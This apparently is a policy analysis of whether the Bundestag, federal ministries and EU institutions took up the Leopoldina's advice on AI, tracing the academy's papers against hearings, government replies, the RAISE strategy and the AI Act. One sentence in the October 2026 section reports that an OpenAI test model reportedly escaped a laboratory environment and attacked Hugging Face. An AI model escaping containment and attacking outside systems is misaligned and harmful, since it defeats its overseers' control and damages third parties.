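# How German and EU policymakers have used the Leopoldina's advice on AI

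## What the Leopoldina has said about AI, and how its influence can be measured

The Leopoldina, Germany's national academy of sciences, was founded in 1652, is based in Halle and has about 1,700 members from almost every field of research. Since 2008 its official tasks have been to represent German science abroad and to advise politicians and the public. Artificial intelligence is one of the subjects it advises on. It is easy to establish what the academy has recommended on AI, but much harder to establish whether the Bundestag (the federal parliament), the federal ministries or the EU institutions used the recommendations, because politicians rarely record where an idea came from.

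### Mandate, money and procedure

The Leopoldina is a registered association, and its advice is not binding. It became the national academy on 14 July 2008. It says the legal basis was a resolution of the Joint Science Conference, in which the federal and state governments coordinate research policy. Public money pays for most of its work. According to its annual report, the *Jahresbericht 2025*, the federal research ministry covers 80 per cent of the core budget and the state of Saxony-Anhalt covers the rest. That budget was 13.801 million euros in 2025, including about 1.6 million for two academies of younger researchers.

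The academy's main funder is therefore also one of the ministries it advises. The academy chooses its own topics, so the ministry is not paying for particular conclusions. But officials and academy staff meet anyway, so contact between them is weak evidence that anyone in the ministry took up a point about AI.

The Leopoldina's specialist committees, members and office make most of the proposals for topics. Politicians only occasionally ask for a summary of the evidence, according to the academy's *Policy Advice in Germany*, which describes its procedure. Once the academy sees a need for advice, it convenes researchers from several disciplines, both members and non-members, who must disclose conflicts of interest. Usually the group also consults people from business, politics and interest groups to make its options more practical, and external experts review the paper before publication.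 The academy then approaches the people it wants to advise through background discussions, parliamentary events and workshops. Background discussions seldom leave a public record, which is one reason evidence of influence is scarce.

Different groups at the Leopoldina write different kinds of papers. Working groups handle topics that need long study. Standing committees follow a field over many years, mainly through symposia and workshops. After the coronavirus pandemic, the Leopoldina added focus groups, which monitor a field continuously and can publish at short notice. The Leopoldina's *Rechenschaftsbericht 2023* lists the focus group on digitalisation as new, and this group now coordinates the academy's work on AI.

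### Whose position a paper carries

A statement (*Stellungnahme*) is a detailed analysis with recommendations or options for action, and sets out the academy's own position. The academy often issues statements jointly with other German academies. The named authors are responsible for the content of a discussion paper, which the academy edits and publishes without adopting as its own position. *Generative AI* (2024), by Simon, Spiecker gen. Döhmann and von Luxburg, is a discussion paper and the academy's best-known paper on the technology behind ChatGPT. According to a notice at the front, its ideas and recommendations "do not represent a positioning of the Academy", and even the three authors need not agree on every point.

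The academy itself has not always kept its own positions separate from the 2024 paper. In her speech to the annual assembly, *Begrüßung und Ansprache der Präsidentin*, the academy's president, Bettina Rockenbach (2025), presented the paper as a discussion of how to make the academy's earlier, general demands on AI concrete. The Leopoldina's overview for the general public, *Artificial intelligence and society*, repeats the paper's argument about bias almost word for word under the academy's own name. A minister who credits "the Leopoldina" with a point from the paper is therefore making an understandable mistake, though strictly speaking the point should be credited to the three professors who wrote it.

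### The papers in order

The Leopoldina's advice addressed machine learning at least as early as 2018, in *Privatheit in Zeiten der Digitalisierung*, a statement on data protection. The Leopoldina wrote it with acatech, the national academy of engineering, and the Akademienunion, the umbrella body of Germany's regional academies. The academies complained that the public and the supervisory authorities knew too little about how companies designed their learning systems and what they used them for. Their proposals included a complete log of where data come from, and "experimental spaces" in which firms could try out new business models, at first without state intervention.

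On 16 June 2021 the same three academies, the Leopoldina, acatech and the Akademienunion, published another statement on algorithms, the 62-page *Digitalisation and Democracy* (2021). The computer scientist Johannes Buchmann and the philosopher Judith Simon were the working group's spokespersons. The academies mainly criticised online platforms, objecting that their algorithms put commercial content ahead of independent information and that no democratically legitimised body controlled the selection. Buchmann's interview about the statement in the Leopoldina's newsletter was headed *Our report pleads for new laws* (2021).

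In their short recommendation on AI itself, the academies called for more research on the explainability and fairness of AI algorithms, and for better implementation of both in practice. They considered AI explainable if human users can understand the important criteria behind a decision, and fair if its decisions are consistent with basic democratic values and fundamental rights, above all equal treatment and protection from discrimination. A research ministry could act on the call for research by funding projects, but the academies named no law or responsible authority for the implementation.

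The Leopoldina published more on AI after ChatGPT was released. It joined the other G7 academies in a statement on AI and society in 2024 and a follow-up on data security in 2025. It also produced papers with German research funders on cooperation between universities and industry in AI. The paper on generative AI appeared in German on 17 October 2024, and a discussion paper on social media and young people's mental health followed in August 2025.

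The latest item is the Leopoldina's policy brief *Agentische KI im Gesundheitssystem* (June 2026), on agentic AI in health care, meaning systems that break a goal into steps and carry them out with software tools. The academy's focus group on medicine produced it, and the text attributes its judgements to the authors. The brief calls on the federal government to include medical foundation models (large general models on which others build applications), and agents based on them, in its technology programme, the Hightech Agenda. It also calls for regional competence centres and for data protection authorities to do more to advise innovators. An official could check in a year whether any of this had happened.

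### The 2024 paper

The generative AI paper contains little that would allow such a check. Simon, who had co-led the 2021 working group, wrote it with the lawyer Indra Spiecker gen. Döhmann and the computer scientist Ulrike von Luxburg. They set out to counter both utopian promises and dystopian warnings, and dismiss talk of a singularity or of AI ending humanity as "pseudo debates". They focus instead on seven problem areas that they regard as real and urgent.

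The first is bias. A system trained on data from 1950 would apply the standards of 1950 unless somebody intervened, but intervening is also a value judgement. When Google's Gemini depicted the US founding fathers with varied skin colours and genders, people argued heatedly about whether a model should reproduce reality or correct it. Simon and colleagues conclude that developers should not settle such questions alone.

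The second area, explainable AI, gets the most technical treatment. The paper gives the example of a bank whose AI model rejects a loan application. A separate explanation system then reports that the applicant, Mr Schmidt, is too old and earns too little. In a complex neural network, however, there is no single true reason for the decision, so the explanation system looks for a plausible one afterwards. Different methods, each technically sound, often produce quite different reasons. A dishonest bank could pair a discriminatory decision system with an explanation system that always gives unobjectionable grounds, and according to the paper, even extensive technical checks from outside could not detect this. The paper also argues that asking a language model to explain itself does not help, because the model merely produces further plausible text. Where an explanation is indispensable, it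 recommends simpler models that people can read directly, such as decision trees, even if the results are somewhat worse.

The third area is deception, which they divide into four kinds:

1. Users may not know that they are talking to a machine, which matters most in settings such as psychotherapy.
2. They may know it and still credit the machine with understanding or empathy, as people did with the simple chatbot ELIZA in the 1960s.
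3. The output itself may deceive, as when criminals fake a relative's voice to obtain money.
4. Users may mistake what a program is doing. A click in a search engine may open an existing document or generate a new text, and the difference is often hard to see.

The remaining areas concern power and control. The fourth is that companies can exploit what they infer about a person to steer decisions through manipulative design or to set one-sided contract terms. The fifth is that many products use the same few foundation models, so one model's error or prejudice can recur across all of them unnoticed. The paper calls AI a critical infrastructure for this reason. The sixth is diffuse responsibility. A person who uses AI to draft a job application still decides what to send, but someone using software with an embedded model may be unable to change the result. On openness, the seventh area, the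 paper cites AlphaFold 3, a protein research tool to which Google DeepMind restricted free access in May 2024. A public authority that builds on a proprietary language model risks similar restrictions. Open models avoid this risk but also make it easier to mass-produce hate comments.

Simon and colleagues conclude that the AI Act, the EU's regulation on artificial intelligence, and other laws address many of these risks "either not at all or only insufficiently", and that regulation is urgently needed. They do not say which article of the Act they would amend, or how. The closest they come to instructions is advising the use of interpretable models where explanation is essential, demanding high transparency and quality standards for foundation models, and calling for affected groups to be involved in decisions about bias. They do not specify a responsible ministry, a threshold or a date for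 any of these. The Leopoldina later described the paper as having supplied "konkrete Leitlinien" (concrete guidelines), which overstates how specific it is. Simon and colleagues are more accurate when they close by saying that there is no simple or ready-to-use solution.

### The addressees

The academy addresses its papers to governments, parliaments and ministries at federal and state level, and to associations, foundations and non-governmental organisations. The two federal ministries that matter most for AI were reorganised in May 2025. The Federal Ministry of Education and Research (BMBF) became the Federal Ministry of Research, Technology and Space (BMFTR), and a new Federal Ministry for Digital Affairs and State Modernisation took over digital policy from the Federal Ministry for Digital and Transport (BMDV). The 2021 statement and the generative AI paper reached the ministries before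 this change, so a search for their influence has to cover both the old and new names.

### A four-step test

Advice can get a shorter or a longer way into policy, and each stage calls for different evidence:

1. A policymaker received the advice. An invitation to an author or a hearing on the paper would show this.
2. A policymaker cited it, in a bill, a committee report, a strategy or a speech.
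3. Its content reappears in policy.
4. A decision changed because of it. This requires some sign that the decision would otherwise have gone differently, such as a draft altered after the advice arrived, with the advice given as the reason.

Uptake here means documented use, which begins at the second step. The steps do not have to happen in order, because a conversation can change a minister's mind without any citation.

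The third step does not establish the fourth, for several reasons. Sometimes the policy proposal came before the advice. The AI Act's transparency duties for high-risk systems look like the 2021 demand for explainability, but the European Commission had proposed the Act on 21 April 2021, eight weeks before the academies published. Sometimes both sides drew on something older. The "experimental spaces" of 2018 resemble the regulatory sandboxes in the AI Act, but Britain's financial regulator had opened a sandbox in 2016. The two ideas also differ, since the academies wanted the state to stay out at first and the Act puts an authority in charge.

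An expert can also bring an idea to policymakers without going through the Leopoldina. Simon and colleagues refer, for the four kinds of deception, to a submission Simon made to the Bundestag's research committee in April 2023, a year and a half before the paper appeared. If a parliamentary document used the same scheme, the committee hearing would be as likely a source as the Leopoldina.

Even a citation does not show how a policymaker used the advice. The American social scientist Donald Pelz distinguished three kinds of use in *Some Expanded Perspectives on Use of Social Science in Public Policy* (1978). In instrumental use, policymakers apply a finding to a particular decision. In conceptual use, research changes how they understand a problem, but the change can't be tied to a single decision. In symbolic use, they use research to support a position they already hold. The fourth step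 mainly captures instrumental use, and a bare citation could reflect any of the three.

This biases the test against papers like the one on generative AI, which offers distinctions and warnings more than policy measures. Any influence it had would be conceptual, and conceptual use leaves few traces in official documents. Finding nothing at step four is therefore weaker evidence that the generative AI paper had no influence than it would be for the 2026 brief, which lists specific requests.

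The Leopoldina has so far published little measurement of its own influence. Its annual report for 2025 records media mentions, invitations and hearings, nearly all of which belong to the first step. Under Strategy 2030, which its governing board adopted in November 2025, the academy plans to develop a systematic way to evaluate its results and to monitor policy developments by topic.

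## Use by the Bundestag, its Enquete Commission and the federal ministries

The best-documented link between the Bundestag and the Leopoldina's work on AI is the philosopher Judith Simon, who advised a parliamentary committee about ChatGPT in April 2023 and co-wrote a paper on generative AI that the academy published almost 18 months later. The federal research ministry and the academy are in regular contact, but when the government had to explain its policy on AI in science in December 2025, it named other advisers.

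### The Enquete Commission

The Bundestag can appoint an Enquete Commission to study a broad subject before it legislates. The commission on AI had nineteen members of parliament and nineteen outside experts. Over two years they held 94 meetings, some of them in six project groups on the economy, the state, health, work and research, mobility, and the media. Their report of about 800 pages, with 71 dissenting opinions, was published on 28 October 2020 as printed paper 19/23700. Schröder and Röspel (2020), who served on the commission as an expert and a member of parliament respectively, then compiled excerpts for trade unionists.

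Most of the academy's advice on AI came too late for the commission's report. The three academies published their statement on digitalisation and democracy nearly eight months after the report, and the paper on generative AI came more than three years after that statement. The 2018 statement on data protection was available to the commission, and a citation of it would reach the second step of the test.

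Some of the commission's conclusions nevertheless resemble the academy's later advice. The German constitution guarantees that courts can review acts of the state. Where an official has discretion, judges need to know the considerations behind the decision. The commission concluded that authorities could not use an AI system for such decisions as long as outsiders could not follow its reasoning. Four years later, Simon, Spiecker gen. Döhmann and von Luxburg (2024) took a similar position on the courts' own use of AI in *Generative KI*, the German version of their paper. They cited software that summarises case files or proposes rulings as an example of a use where transparency is indispensable. They argued that human oversight would not solve the problem, because anyone checking the summary of a long criminal file would lose the time the software had saved.

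The commission also considered AI that only advises an official. It reasoned that if caseworkers typically follow the software's recommendation, the recommendation itself may burden the citizen and need a legal basis. Simon and colleagues likewise distinguished AI that assists a human decision from AI that in effect decides, with a person stepping in only in exceptional cases. Both groups also set aside the debate about AI with human abilities. The commission thought such AI very unlikely in the short or medium term, so it concentrated on existing, specialised systems.

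The commission wrote first, so the similarities do not show that the academy influenced it. They more likely arose because the lawyers and computer scientists in both groups worked from the same legal principles and technical facts. Simon and colleagues did not cite the commission's report, so there is no sign that the commission influenced them either.

Lothar Schröder, one of the commission's nineteen experts, sat on the federal board of the trade union ver.di until September 2019. He marked 21 of the union's demands green, yellow or red according to how far he thought the commission had agreed with them. Fifteen were green, four yellow and two red. The two red demands were for state-funded part-time leave for training and for protection for whistleblowers. These ratings are an interested party's judgement of agreement, and are not evidence that the commission adopted anything because ver.di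 had asked for it.

Even so, Schröder could draw up the table only because the union's demands were specific. One was that anyone who uses a chatbot must always disclose it, and a reader can check the report for that. It would be much harder to judge whether a report had met the academies' 2021 request for "better implementation" of explainability.

### Judith Simon and the committees

The Bundestag's research committee held a public session on ChatGPT on 26 April 2023. It had taken up the subject on its own initiative, with no bill on the table. According to the Bundestag's *Tagesordnung 44. Sitzung* (2023), the committee invited seven experts:

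- three professors, Kristian Kersting, Doris Weßels and Judith Simon
- two representatives of the German AI industry association
- a member of the Chaos Computer Club, an association of hackers
- Steffen Albrecht of the Bundestag's own Office of Technology Assessment (TAB)

The agenda lists Simon under the University of Hamburg. It does not mention that she had been one of two spokespersons for the academies' 2021 statement or that she belonged to the German Ethics Council.

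The committee also had a study from its own advisers, TAB's *Study on ChatGPT for the German Bundestag* (2023), which it had commissioned in February and published on 21 April, five days before the session. The study explained how language models had developed and what they could do, so members did not need to wait for an academy to provide this information.

Simon's written submission, committee paper 20(18)108b, is also dated 21 April. Simon and colleagues cite it, along with a 2024 article on AI in scientific research, for their four kinds of deception.

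The committee probably received an earlier version of the scheme. In slides from December 2023, which the Ethics Council put online, Simon (2023) listed a "threefold" deception among the problems of generative AI. The 2024 paper lists at least four kinds. If Simon was still listing three in December, she is unlikely to have already given the committee four in April. The difference could help to trace later borrowing, since three kinds of deception in a parliamentary document would suggest that it drew on Simon's own talks, and four would suggest the academy's paper.

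Academics can advise politicians on a new technology sooner by speaking to them in person. Simon could speak to members from all the parliamentary groups while ChatGPT was still new to them. The academy's paper came much later, but it had a lawyer and a computer scientist as co-authors, and it covered the technical limits of explanation in more detail than a committee session usually allows.

The personal route also makes the academy's influence harder to measure. Of the three people who wrote the 2024 paper, the academy lists only von Luxburg as a member, so a count of academy members among the experts would miss Simon. A search of hearing transcripts for the word "Leopoldina" could miss her too. But it would also be wrong to credit the academy with everything Simon told the committee, since she spoke for herself and had other professional roles.

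The academy also cannot simply send someone to a hearing, because parliamentary groups propose the experts. For the digital committee's hearing on generative AI, the CDU/CSU group proposed Jonas Andrulis, the founder of the German AI company Aleph Alpha, according to the Bundestag's list of experts (2023). A group has good reason to pick people who will support its position. An invitation can therefore be what Pelz called symbolic use, and does not by itself show that anyone was open to persuasion.

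The timing of the 2024 paper was also unlucky. The digital committee held its hearing on 24 May 2023 (Bundestag, *Wortprotokoll der 38. Sitzung*, 2023), and the research committee held one on 15 May 2024 on a CDU/CSU motion to strengthen AI as a key technology (Bundestag, *Protokoll der 71. Sitzung*, 2024). The academy published the paper by Simon and colleagues five months after the second hearing, on 17 October. The governing coalition collapsed on 6 November, so the members who had questioned experts at these hearings had less than three weeks of normal parliamentary business in which to use the paper. Germany elected a new Bundestag in February 2025.

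Both documented citations linking the Bundestag and the 2024 paper are in the paper, which cites Simon's submission and a 2021 overview by the Bundestag's research service. It cites the overview on countries, including Brazil, China and Estonia, that are developing AI to support or even replace judges' decisions. Parliament received Simon's ideas in 2023, which meets the first step of the four-step test, but the credit belongs more to Simon than to the academy.

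### The research ministry

Contact between the academy and the research ministry is easy to document. A state secretary from the ministry attended the academy's annual assembly on AI in September 2025. In her speech there, Rockenbach announced that the research minister, Dorothee Bär, would give the keynote at a summit on research and innovation that the academy was holding with partners in November. Rockenbach expected Bär to talk about the Hightech Agenda, which puts AI first among six key technologies. Because the agenda already existed, the invitation is not evidence that the academy had shaped it.

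The academy had proposals to offer the ministry. In two papers, the organisers of the 2024 summit on AI argued that universities and companies cooperate less in AI than in other fields, and that outstanding researchers are leaving for technology companies earlier and earlier in their careers. They proposed, among other things, strategic investment in regional networks of universities, research institutes and firms.

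The ministry is funding a network of this kind in Saxony-Anhalt, with up to 85 projects on digital care and health over eight years, and the academy gave it space at the assembly. Rockenbach presented the network as an example of how AI research reaches practice, and did not claim that the academy's advice had led to the funding, although this looks like the third step, in which advice reappears in policy.

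Rockenbach's one claim of influence on governments was that the G7 academies' statements on AI had fed into the preparations for the G7 leaders' meetings in 2024 and 2025. She named no government document that used the statements, so this shows at most that officials received them.

The ministry could have drawn on the statements of 2018 and 2021 for its 2023 AI action plan, but not on the 2024 paper. All of these papers were available by December 2025, when the federal government answered 31 questions from the Greens on AI in science (Bundesregierung 2025, printed paper 21/3357). The research ministry sent the reply. The names of the Leopoldina, acatech and the German Ethics Council appear in neither the questions nor the answers.

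The government did name other bodies. It pointed to the Wissenschaftsrat, which advises the federal and state governments on research policy and was about to set up a working group on AI in research. It cited the German Research Foundation (DFG) on the risks of AI and on trust in it. The DFG had issued guidelines on generative AI in 2023 and, on 11 December 2025, six days before the government's reply, added one on the review of funding applications. The government also referred to recommendations on AI in science communication from a discussion platform that the ministry runs.

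These choices are understandable. The DFG funds research, so researchers have to take notice of its rules, while the Leopoldina's guidelines on language models cover only its own publications. The government was describing rules already in force, so an academy's arguments about bias or deception would not have helped it much.

One question did concern the 2024 paper's subject. The Greens asked how the federal government judged German researchers' dependence on proprietary models from companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The government replied that the use of AI in science is specific to each discipline and goes well beyond common consumer tools, and listed the computing centres it funds.

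The paper's example of AlphaFold 3 is awkward for this reply, because Google DeepMind restricted access to that specialised research tool. An official who had taken the paper seriously would have had to address the risk of such restrictions, so the omission is modest evidence that the paper did not influence the reply.

The government's silence is weaker evidence on decisions that were still open, because it declined to give details of ongoing matters. It said these belong to the protected core of executive responsibility. Elsewhere it said only that it was in contact with the "relevant actors" in each discipline, and the answer does not make clear whether these include the Leopoldina.

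### The law implementing the AI Act

The Bundestag scheduled a debate and vote for 11 June 2026 on the government's bill to implement the AI Act, number 21/4594 (Hausding, 2026, *Abstimmung über die Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz*). The bill can do little about the complaint by Simon and colleagues that the Act leaves many risks uncovered, because an EU regulation applies directly in every member state and a national implementing law has little room to add new duties for AI companies. It can settle which authorities supervise compliance with the rules and how they do so.

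Neither the 2021 recommendation on AI nor the 2024 paper proposed a supervisory authority, so legislators had no specific advice from the academy to adopt or reject on that question. The government had already told the Greens in December 2025 that the Bundesnetzagentur, the federal network regulator, would take the central role. It also wanted the Act applied without excessive bureaucracy and with a clearer exemption for research. Simon and colleagues had stressed almost the opposite, that the existing rules did too little.

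### The October 2026 answer on AI safety

In October 2026 the government answered a parliamentary question on the safety of powerful AI models. It said that more research was needed, according to the Bundestag's *Bundesregierung will Standards für KI-Sicherheit stärken* (2026). It also said that it was expanding its capacity to assess advanced models independently and that it supported common safety standards.

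In the news report *Bundesregierung*, which covers this answer and a second one about AI-written software, Hesse (2026) named two state bodies as the sources of expertise: the Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) and the German AI Safety and Security Institute, which the government plans to expand. The BSI expects attackers to exploit known security flaws faster with the help of AI. It had examined a July 2026 incident in which an OpenAI test model reportedly left a laboratory environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It was also in contact with Anthropic about the company's Mythos model but had not tested the model itself.

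Hesse's short article does not mention the Leopoldina, though it could easily have left out an adviser the government had named. The 2024 paper would have been of little use here anyway, because none of its seven problem areas concerns AI that finds security flaws or breaks into other systems. To deal with such AI, the government needs people who can test models, and it is building up its own staff for this.

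The government also says in its answers that it is planning a framework contract worth up to 250 million euros for secure and "sovereign" AI platform services. This comes closer to the paper, as it fits the warning that a public authority can lose access to a proprietary model. But the idea was by then too common to trace to one paper. The Greens had already argued for digital sovereignty in their questions of December 2025, and they credited the European Commission with part of the argument.

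The government's current practice on software conflicts with the paper's general concern about AI that users cannot see. The standard terms for federal IT purchases contain no special duty to disclose which parts of a program an AI wrote. Simon and colleagues had not asked for labels on code, so the government did not reject a recommendation of theirs. The government also has no plans for a separate report on the overall risks of generative AI, which would have been an obvious place to cite the academy.

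### The paper on social media

The Leopoldina's discussion paper of August 2025 on social media and young people's mental health seems to have had a livelier reception. Members of the academy's focus group on digitalisation did much of the work on it. AI is only part of its subject. A platform can use AI to simulate a relationship with a young person and respond better to their needs, but it can then abuse the resulting trust to influence what they think and do. AI can also detect hate speech and bullying automatically, but it gives the operator a closer view of every user's behaviour.

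Within weeks of publication, Rockenbach told the annual assembly that the paper had attracted a gratifying amount of attention in the media, among the public and in politics. In the same speech she discussed the paper on generative AI, which had been out for eleven months, but made no such claim for it. The subject probably explains part of the difference, since most politicians know families who argue about phones, while far fewer have had to consider whether an explanation system for a neural network can be trusted.

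Attention meets only the first step of the test. Rockenbach did not name any minister, party or bill that had taken up the social media paper, and as president of the academy she had an interest in describing its reception favourably.

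## Use by the EU institutions

The clearest case of an EU institution using academies' advice on AI is the European Commission's 2025 strategy for AI in science. Its centrepiece is a virtual research institute much like one the Commission's scientific advisers had proposed in 2024. The advisers relied on a consortium of European academies, but the Leopoldina does not appear in the published lists of contributors. The Leopoldina's own papers of 2021 and 2024 dealt more with regulation, and the first appeared after the Commission had proposed the AI Act.

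### How a national academy reaches Brussels

SAPEA (Science Advice for Policy by European Academies) reviews the evidence for the Commission's seven Chief Scientific Advisors before they write an opinion. It consists of five networks with more than a hundred member academies, according to acatech's *Policy advice at European level*. One of these networks is the federation of medical academies, which the Leopoldina lists among its *International Networks*. Of the German academies, acatech is the most involved, having coordinated SAPEA since 2016. Other academies contribute mainly by nominating experts when SAPEA asks for them.

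The Leopoldina has a more prominent place in the European Science Advisors Forum (ESAF), founded in 2014. The academy's president represents Germany there at the federal government's request, according to the Leopoldina's *International Science Policy*, and the academy also sits on the executive committee. Under the forum's rules, set out in ESAF's *Members*, however, governments nominate the members, but these "do not formally represent their country".

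The seat shows that the federal government trusts the academy, but the forum is a poor channel for advice on AI because it exists to exchange experience of how to advise governments. According to the minutes of the September 2023 annual meeting, ESAF's *Annual Meeting 2023* (2024), the Commission official Alessandro Allegra said that the forum was not the place to produce scientific advice collectively. Allegra also asked what happened to members' reports after they were emailed round the network.

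At the same meeting another Commission official, Jacques Verraes, presented the advisers' forthcoming opinion on AI in science, so the information went from the Commission to the academies. The Leopoldina's agenda item was a communiqué on climate change. The Leopoldina's representative, Lucian Brujan, also proposed that permanent representatives run the forum's daily business. The forum now has such representatives, and Brujan is Germany's. Leopoldina proposals have rarely been matched by later results at European level, as this one was, but it did not concern AI, and a working group had already been looking for ways to share out the work.

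The academy also has direct contact with EU politicians. Academia Europaea's *Towards the European Fifth Freedom and Global Competition* announced Rockenbach as a speaker alongside the research commissioner, Ekaterina Zaharieva, and the MEP Christian Ehler. The European Research Council's programme *Voices from Science* (2026) lists Rockenbach as giving a welcome address with the council's president at an EU-level conference on research policy in June 2026. These events were about research policy in general, so they are not evidence that anyone received advice on AI.

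### From SAPEA's review to RAISE

In July 2023 the Commission asked how it could speed up the responsible use of AI in science. SAPEA's working group collected evidence from October to January through literature searches and three expert workshops. The resulting review, *Successful and timely uptake of artificial intelligence in science in the EU* (2024), described a widening gap between universities and companies. Universities had released most of the significant machine learning systems until 2014, but companies had since taken the lead because they had more computing power, data and staff. Researchers therefore relied on commercial models that they could not fully inspect, which made results harder to reproduce.

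The Group of Chief Scientific Advisors (2024) based its recommendations on this diagnosis, in an opinion with the same title as the review. Its main proposal was a publicly funded institute spread across several sites, called EDIRAS. Commissioners Margrethe Vestager and Iliana Ivanova received the review and the opinion on 15 April 2024, according to acatech's *We need A new European institute for AI in science* (2024).

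The Commission published its plans on 8 October 2025, in the European Commission's *A European Strategy for Artificial Intelligence in Science* (2025). They centre on RAISE, the Resource for AI Science in Europe, which is meant to pool computing power, data, researchers and funding. Most of the advisers' main recommendations have a counterpart in the strategy:

| The advisers' recommendation, 2024 | The Commission's plan, 2025 |
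|---|---|
| A distributed institute for AI in science | RAISE, a virtual institute, with a pilot worth 108 million euros |
| A European AI in Science Council | No separate council, but an academic advisory board for RAISE |
| Fair access to computing power and data | Up to 600 million euros for access to very large AI computing centres, and "data labs" to prepare datasets |
| Money for AI models specialised in science | Funding for such models in the RAISE pilot |
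| An EU node to monitor AI in research | Indicators of how scientists use AI, and a hub to evaluate scientific models |
| Funding to measure AI's environmental impact | No corresponding action |

The European AI Research Council stopped being a separate proposal before the strategy came out. In its notice inviting researchers to comment on its plans, the European Commission announced the council and said it would take the form of RAISE.

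The use of this advice is documented. The strategy states in a footnote that it is "informed by the recommendations of the Commission's Scientific Advice Mechanism", the system to which SAPEA and the advisers belong, and its first footnote cites SAPEA's review. These footnotes satisfy the second step of the test. The table shows that the content reappeared in the strategy, which satisfies the third.

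It is less certain whether the advice changed a decision, because RAISE has a second possible origin. In July 2024, while seeking another term as Commission president, Ursula von der Leyen promised a "CERN for AI", named after the particle physics laboratory near Geneva. The Commission intends RAISE to fulfil that promise, according to Science Business' *The EU's AI in science plan gets a mixed reception*. The advisers saw the promise as a response to their own work. European Interest reported that their chair, Nicole Grobert, said it was "great to see this proposal gaining traction". But many others had called for a CERN for AI, so von der Leyen could have got the idea from someone else.

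The design of RAISE is better evidence of the advisers' influence than its existence is. The advisers had recommended a distributed institute, and RAISE will link existing centres across Europe. In this respect it is closer to their advice than to CERN, which is a large laboratory in one place. Critics in Science Business' *The European Commission is playing with words* complained that the Commission's initiatives bore little resemblance to CERN. The Commission might have chosen a distributed institute even without the advice, however, because it is cheaper and spares governments a fight over the site.

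The Commission attributed the plan to monitor AI in science to the Heitor report, a 2024 review of EU research funding, although the advisers had recommended monitoring earlier that year. Several groups often recommend the same thing, and officials may cite only one.

### The Leopoldina's part in this chain

SAPEA received 172 nominations for its working group, which had six members, from institutions in Poland, Switzerland, the Netherlands, Czechia, Portugal and the United Kingdom. None of the eight academies it thanked for helping to identify the members was German. The Dutch academy, KNAW, nominated the computer scientist Paul Groth, and the Swiss academies nominated the co-chair Andrea Emilio Rizzoli, according to SCNAT's *Successful and timely uptake of artificial intelligence in science in the EU*. The Leopoldina may have nominated candidates who were not chosen, but SAPEA did not publish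 the unsuccessful nominations.

SAPEA wanted to include younger researchers and people who were not fellows of academies, so the selection rules did not favour a traditional academy's most obvious candidates. Four of the six people selected were in mid-career. The Leopoldina could still have nominated people who were not its members.

Eight of the 37 experts at the workshops worked at German institutions, but SAPEA did not say who had proposed them, and it found some experts through its own research. None of the four peer reviewers came from Germany. The Leopoldina does not appear in the advisers' lists of people consulted and references, or in the Commission's strategy. The only clear role for a German academy was organisational. An acatech employee is listed among the SAPEA staff as coordinator.

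In the strategy, the Commission warns that researchers who lack public computing power turn to private providers and become dependent on their proprietary models. Simon and colleagues had given the same warning a year earlier, with AlphaFold 3 as their example. The similarity doesn't show that the Commission used their 2024 paper, because SAPEA had described this dependence six months before them and the Commission cites SAPEA. The Commission also presents AlphaFold as a Nobel-winning success with two million users but, like the German government in its reply to the Greens, doesn't mention the restrictions on AlphaFold 3.

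### The AI Act

SAPEA's review and the advisers' opinion were about research policy, and the AI Act exempts systems built solely for scientific research. The Leopoldina's concerns about bias, explanation and foundation models belong mainly to the Act itself, whose timetable left its papers little room:

| Date | AI Act | Academy papers |
|---|---|---|
| 21 April 2021 | Commission proposes the Act | |
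| 16 June 2021 | | Statement on digitalisation and democracy |
| December 2022 | Council adopts its position | |
| June 2023 | Parliament adopts its position | |
| December 2023 | Negotiators reach political agreement | |
| 1 August 2024 | Act enters into force | |
| 17 October 2024 | | Paper on generative AI |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models begin to apply | |
| 19 November 2025 | Commission proposes to delay parts of the Act | |

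The 2024 paper calls for high transparency and quality standards for foundation models. The Act contains similar requirements, but the match is misleading as evidence that the EU used the paper. The Act calls these models "general-purpose AI models". Article 53 requires their providers to keep technical documentation, inform the companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Under Article 55, providers of the most powerful models must also test them, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against attack. The Act also covers the risk, raised in the paper, that one model's fault could recur in many products, because the Act's definition of systemic risk includes harm that can spread "at scale across the value chain".

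The paper cannot have influenced the Act's transparency duties, because negotiators had agreed on them ten months before it appeared, and the Act had already been in force for eleven weeks. The duties also only partly match the professors' advice. The Act mostly requires providers of ordinary models to document what they have built, and it sets no general minimum for quality.

The paper would have been more useful in November 2023, when Germany, France and Italy were pressing for codes of conduct in place of binding rules for foundation models. By October 2024 it could still influence only the code of practice that explains how providers can meet their duties. Drafting of the code had begun a few weeks earlier and ended in July 2025. The drafters had to decide what providers should document and which tests they should run, and the paper's general call for high standards gave them little help.

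The 2021 statement came early enough to influence Parliament and the Council. Parliament's 2023 position included a right to an explanation of certain decisions made with high-risk AI. This right, now Article 86 of the AI Act, resembles the academies' demand for explainability. But EU data protection law had given people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in some automated decisions since 2018, so legislators could have built on that law without reading the statement.

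The 2024 paper's argument about explanations would be easier to recognise, because it casts doubt on the value of a right to an explanation. If a dishonest bank can generate harmless reasons for a discriminatory decision, a customer gains little from being entitled to reasons. Guidance that told companies to use directly readable models for such decisions would suggest more strongly that the EU had used the paper than another general demand for transparency would. Even then, the idea could have come through SAPEA, whose reference list includes a 2019 article by the American computer scientist Cynthia Rudin that urges developers to use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions.

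The Commission's proposal of November 2025 mostly moved away from the paper's call for more regulation. It would postpone the main duties for high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027 at the latest, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. It would also give providers of existing generative systems more time to mark their output as artificial, although Simon and colleagues had warned about deception. Companies would no longer have to train their staff in AI, though governments would encourage them to. The proposal would also let companies use sensitive personal data more widely to detect and correct bias, which is closer to the paper's concerns.

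The Commission justified the delay by citing missing technical standards and the burden on companies. It was not responding to the paper, so the proposal does not show that anyone had read the paper and rejected it. But by then the paper had been out for thirteen months, and its claim that existing law did too little had not prevailed.

### The Digital Services Act

The 2021 statement mainly criticised how platforms select content, so it has more in common with the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The Commission had again acted first, closing its public consultation in September 2020 and proposing the law that December, six months before the academies published. The proposal already required very large platforms to explain the main criteria behind their recommendations and to offer an option that did not rely on profiling users.

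Only the amendments made between June 2021 and the political agreement in April 2022 could have drawn on the statement. The final law's recitals refer to other laws and official opinions and do not credit academic studies, so committee papers and the explanations attached to amendments would be better places to look for a citation. Without a citation there, the similarity does not show that the statement influenced the law.

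### The G7 academies

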